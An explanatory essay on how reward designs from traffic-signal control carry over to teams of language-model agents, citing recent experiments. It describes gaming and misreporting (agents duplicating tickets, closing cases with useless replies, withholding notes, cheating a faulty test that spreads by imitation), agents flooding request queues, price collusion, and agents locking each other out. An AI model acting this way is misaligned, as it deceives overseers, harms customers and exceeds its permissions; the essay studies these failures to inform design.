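The support agent earns 1 point for each ticket it closes, and the ticketing system counts a forwarded ticket as closed. It loses 0.1 points for each minute of work because computing time costs money. Solving a hard ticket takes six minutes and earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points, while forwarding it takes one minute and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent learns to forward all 80 hard tickets. The billing agent loses 1 point for each case still waiting at the end of the day. The two scores add up to the company's result, which is the number of problems solved minus the cost of the support agent's time.

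| Plan | Support's score | Billing's score | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward all 80 hard tickets | 168 | −24 | 144 |
| Forward 56 and solve 24 | 156 | 0 | 156 |

When the support agent forwards everything, it earns 12 extra points, but the company loses 12 and 24 customers get no answer. The support agent has time for the better plan, which takes 440 of its 480 minutes. Banning forwarding would not work, because the support agent would then need 720 minutes for its tickets.

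### Three remedies applied to the example

Under a backlog rule like max pressure, the support agent compares forwarding one hard ticket in the next minute with completing a sixth of one itself. If 12 hard tickets are waiting at support and b cases at billing, forwarding scores 12 − b and solving scores 12/6 = 2, so the agent should forward while b is below 10. Easy tickets enter the same comparison. The rule requires both backlogs and both working speeds, but no forecast of demand.

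An agent may be able to change the number of tickets, whereas a traffic signal can't change how many cars its detectors count. If the support agent opens a duplicate of every hard ticket, its 12 become 24, and the rule lets it forward tickets until 20 cases are waiting at billing. The billing agent can leave solved cases open until the evening so that it appears full and receives less work.

Adding a share α of the billing agent's score to the support agent's reward lowers the reward for forwarding to 0.9 − α when billing is full, so solving gives a higher reward if α is above 0.5. When billing has room, the reward for forwarding is still 0.9. The designer has to choose α, and if the workload varies from day to day, the support agent also needs to observe the length of billing's queue.

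A shared score also lets both agents gain from false results. Suppose the billing agent closes its 24 waiting cases with a stock reply that solves nothing, which raises its score by 24 points. With α = 0.6, the support agent gains 14.4 points from the same closures, so it has less reason to report them.

The designer scores marginal contribution by comparing the company's result with what it would have been if the support agent had solved the ticket itself. Forwarding then earns +0.5 when billing has room and −0.5 when it is full. The designer must estimate the alternative result, and that estimate must not depend on the agent's own behaviour. If the designer instead compares the result with a day without the support agent, the agent can raise its score by making others depend on it. For example, it could leave information out of its case notes so that billing would fail on ten more cases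 without its help. Its measured contribution would rise by 10, although the company would gain nothing.

All three remedies have some support outside traffic, from work on radio and computer networks. But the programs in those networks could not invent a ticket or write a misleading note, so claims about how language-model agents would game the remedies still rest on analogy.

### Marginal credit in teams of language models

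*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests marginal credit on small teams of language models that communicate only through a written record. To value a message, its method, C3, returns to the point just before the message, substitutes a different one and lets the rest of the team finish the task. This gives an actual result for the alternative, which is impossible on a real road.

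In a team of two, one model planned the solution to a maths problem and the other wrote it. C3 tried each alternative message four times. Its ranking correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 tries, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic trained on the same runs. Training with C3 also beat the stronger of two rival methods by about 8 percentage points on a standard set of maths problems.

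The method is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. In the support example, a customer may have called the bank in the meantime, and restoring the text of the conversation would not undo the call. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply to such hidden conditions. Replays also take more computation as teams grow. Eight runs per problem spread over five decision points give fewer than two alternatives per decision, which is too few to compare.

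Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use a comparison that takes less computation. They reward the planning model with the team's result minus the result when the other model works alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on the same set of maths problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four base models. On a second maths test, three of the models improved by 10 to 15 points but the fourth got 12.5 points worse. The method also needed extra runs, so training took more computation than with a shared reward.

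Removing an agent can distort the comparison because, as *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out, the remaining model then receives an unfamiliar input. The difference in results reflects both what the missing agent contributed and how well the remaining model handles that input.

These experiments support marginal credit for small teams that share one goal and work on text. There is little evidence on larger groups. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers, only six of which deal with several agents.

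### Language models as signal controllers

Language models can also control simulated traffic signals. In *CoLLMLight* (2025), Yuan, Lai and Liu put a language model at each intersection and give it data on nearby lanes as well as its own. The model reasons briefly if the surrounding lanes are clear. If several are congested, it predicts how each possible phase would affect them before choosing one. Training favoured the phase that led to the shortest queues in the neighbourhood over the next five steps.

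The table gives average travel times in seconds. LLMLight is an earlier language-model controller that considers only its own intersection. The third row shows results for a model with no traffic training that was given CoLLMLight's prompts and neighbourhood data.

| Controller | New York 1 | New York 2 | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 1,223 | 1,567 | 283 | 273 | 266 | 325 | 348 |
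| LLMLight | 1,187 | 1,599 | 275 | 269 | 259 | 312 | 332 |
| Untrained model with neighbourhood data | 1,154 | 1,446 | 331 | 311 | 306 | 343 | 354 |
| CoLLMLight | 921 | 1,219 | 276 | 267 | 259 | 304 | 326 |

CoLLMLight's trips were 22% and 24% shorter than LLMLight's in New York, but the two controllers were within 1% of each other in Jinan. Older learned controllers showed a similar pattern, with cooperation mattering most on short, busy roads. Yuan and colleagues measure how strongly each intersection is connected to its neighbours, using the traffic and road length between them. With the first New York traffic pattern, the average intersection was less connected than in Jinan, but the most connected one scored 2.5, against 0.7 in Jinan. The benefit of cooperation may therefore come from a few critical intersections.

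CoLLMLight has more information than LLMLight and a different training target, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. The untrained model's trips were longer than LLMLight's in Jinan and Hangzhou, which suggests that information alone is not enough.

*DGLight* (2026) uses a learned critic to train a language model to control traffic signals, and *ProcessLight* (2026) gives the model at each intersection a guide for reasoning step by step.

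The remedies for these controllers depend on features of traffic. A car that leaves one signal arrives at the next, the roads determine which signals are neighbours, and detectors can count the queues. One city owns all the signals and can give them a common objective. Agents that handle tickets, write code or trade may have none of these advantages.

### Requests that agents can multiply

The max-pressure proof assumes that signals cannot create cars, but AI agents can add to the load on a computer system by sending more requests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system of limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

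The length of such a queue is a poor measure of how much work is waiting. A backlog rule would give priority to the agents that sent the most requests, which would encourage them to send more. Allowing only one open request per job might make the queue's length reflect the work again. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. The likely failure of a backlog rule is an inference from the flooding seen in the experiment.

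### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Signals affect one another only through traffic, but language-model agents can also influence one another through what they read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

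Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

None of the traffic remedies addresses this cheating. The cheat uses no shared capacity, so there is no backlog to compare. It also doesn't lower teammates' scores, so adding a share of those scores to an agent's reward would not discourage it. If teammates' accepted cheats count towards the shared score, the added share would even reward the agent for spreading the method. Scoring each agent's marginal contribution would help only if the team's score distinguished solved problems from passed tests. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

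Detection alone gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheating to 20%. After the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

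The agents' models did not change during these experiments, so the spread did not depend on further training. A designer who improves only the training reward could miss an influence that appears after deployment. The choice of model still mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Which agents count as neighbours

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could read the code of six others. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents limited the overall share of cheaters to 12%.

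In these networks, influence passed between neighbours, as it does on roads, but the experimenter chose which agents were linked. If a company gives all its agents one shared record, every agent is a neighbour of every other, and cheating can spread to all of them in a single step. Limiting whose work each agent can read might slow the spread, though the experiment did not test this directly. It found 26% cheating in networks with tight clusters and 34% in networks with random links, but it had little statistical power to detect a difference of that size.

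The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would start and spread this way in practice.

Agents can also act alike without contact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that many agents may run on the same few models and therefore fail in the same way at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their branch of the code.

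This similarity weakens a remedy that considers one agent at a time. Suppose ten copies of the support agent each see that billing has room for one more case. Each would be right to forward a case if the others did not, but if they all reason alike, billing receives ten cases. A neighbourhood reward limited to nearby agents would also miss copies of the same model elsewhere in the company. Experiments support the claim that agents make similar choices, but the effect of that similarity on these remedies is an inference.

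### Shared resources under scarcity

The closest test of local objectives outside traffic is *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which simulated four electricity users with a shared energy reserve, all controlled by copies of the same language model. Each user had surplus energy by day and needed energy at night. It could store energy, reduce its demand, contribute to the reserve or draw from it. Each was instructed to maintain its own supply, with no mention of protecting the reserve, and could not communicate with the others.

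The reserve renewed itself, but more slowly if the agents drew it down too far. The researchers kept demand fixed and varied the renewal rate. When demand was no higher than the maximum renewal rate, models from three companies all preserved the reserve. When demand was 20% above that maximum, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum. Between rounds 5 and 7, the reserve fell below the level at which it renewed fastest, and all four agents later had less energy.

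This resembles the traffic results in which local rewards did little harm until roads filled up. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish users would preserve the reserve if each planned well and gave enough weight to the future, so the local objective alone doesn't explain the failure. The language models behaved as if they were too impatient. As at Lämmer's two intersections, none of them gained in the long run. The experiment did not give the agents a shared objective, so it does not show whether one would have helped.

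Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, also finds that scarcity matters. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Groups that combined different models with learning overloaded the resource more than the simplest group did when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when there was more room. In one version with room for a single agent, the agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, yet those in the favoured faction made the winning choice 84% of the time.

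The simplest group had an unfair advantage because its agents flipped coins weighted by the ratio of capacity to population, which the learning agents did not know. With room for one of seven agents, this method causes an overload only about 26% of the time. The learning agents were also very small language models that predicted the next number in a list of past demand, and they learned by adjusting a single number. The study supports checking capacity before deployment, but its results may not apply to agents that can plan and negotiate.

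### Agents with different owners

A city can change the reward of every signal it owns, but Hammond and colleagues argue that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop the agents independently. If another company owned the billing agent in the example, the support agent's owner would have no reason to include the billing agent's score in the support agent's objective.

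A price could replace the shared score. If the billing company charged more than 0.5 points for each case it received when full, the support agent would do better to solve the extra tickets itself. This has the same effect as setting α above 0.5 and doesn't require the owners to share an objective. But the billing company could charge for delays it had caused or invented. Hammond and colleagues review ways for agents to learn to pay one another to cooperate, but at the time of their review, researchers had tested these only on relatively simple learners.

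Sharing scores can be harmful when the owners are supposed to compete. If each seller's agent received a share of its rivals' profits, it would have a reason to keep prices high. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents with separate profit goals colluded even without such a reward. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's prices through the public listings when they had no direct channel.

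Agents with the same owner may also lack a common objective. In another of these experiments, three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, and they shut down one another's processes and locked one another out of their accounts. Only one of the three instructions could succeed, so no way of sharing scores would have satisfied them all. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or did not end.

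Communication might let agents find their own rules, but the evidence is mixed. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared fisheries, pastures and limits on pollution. Even the best models avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extended the fishery to let five agents discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. The agents drafted rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.
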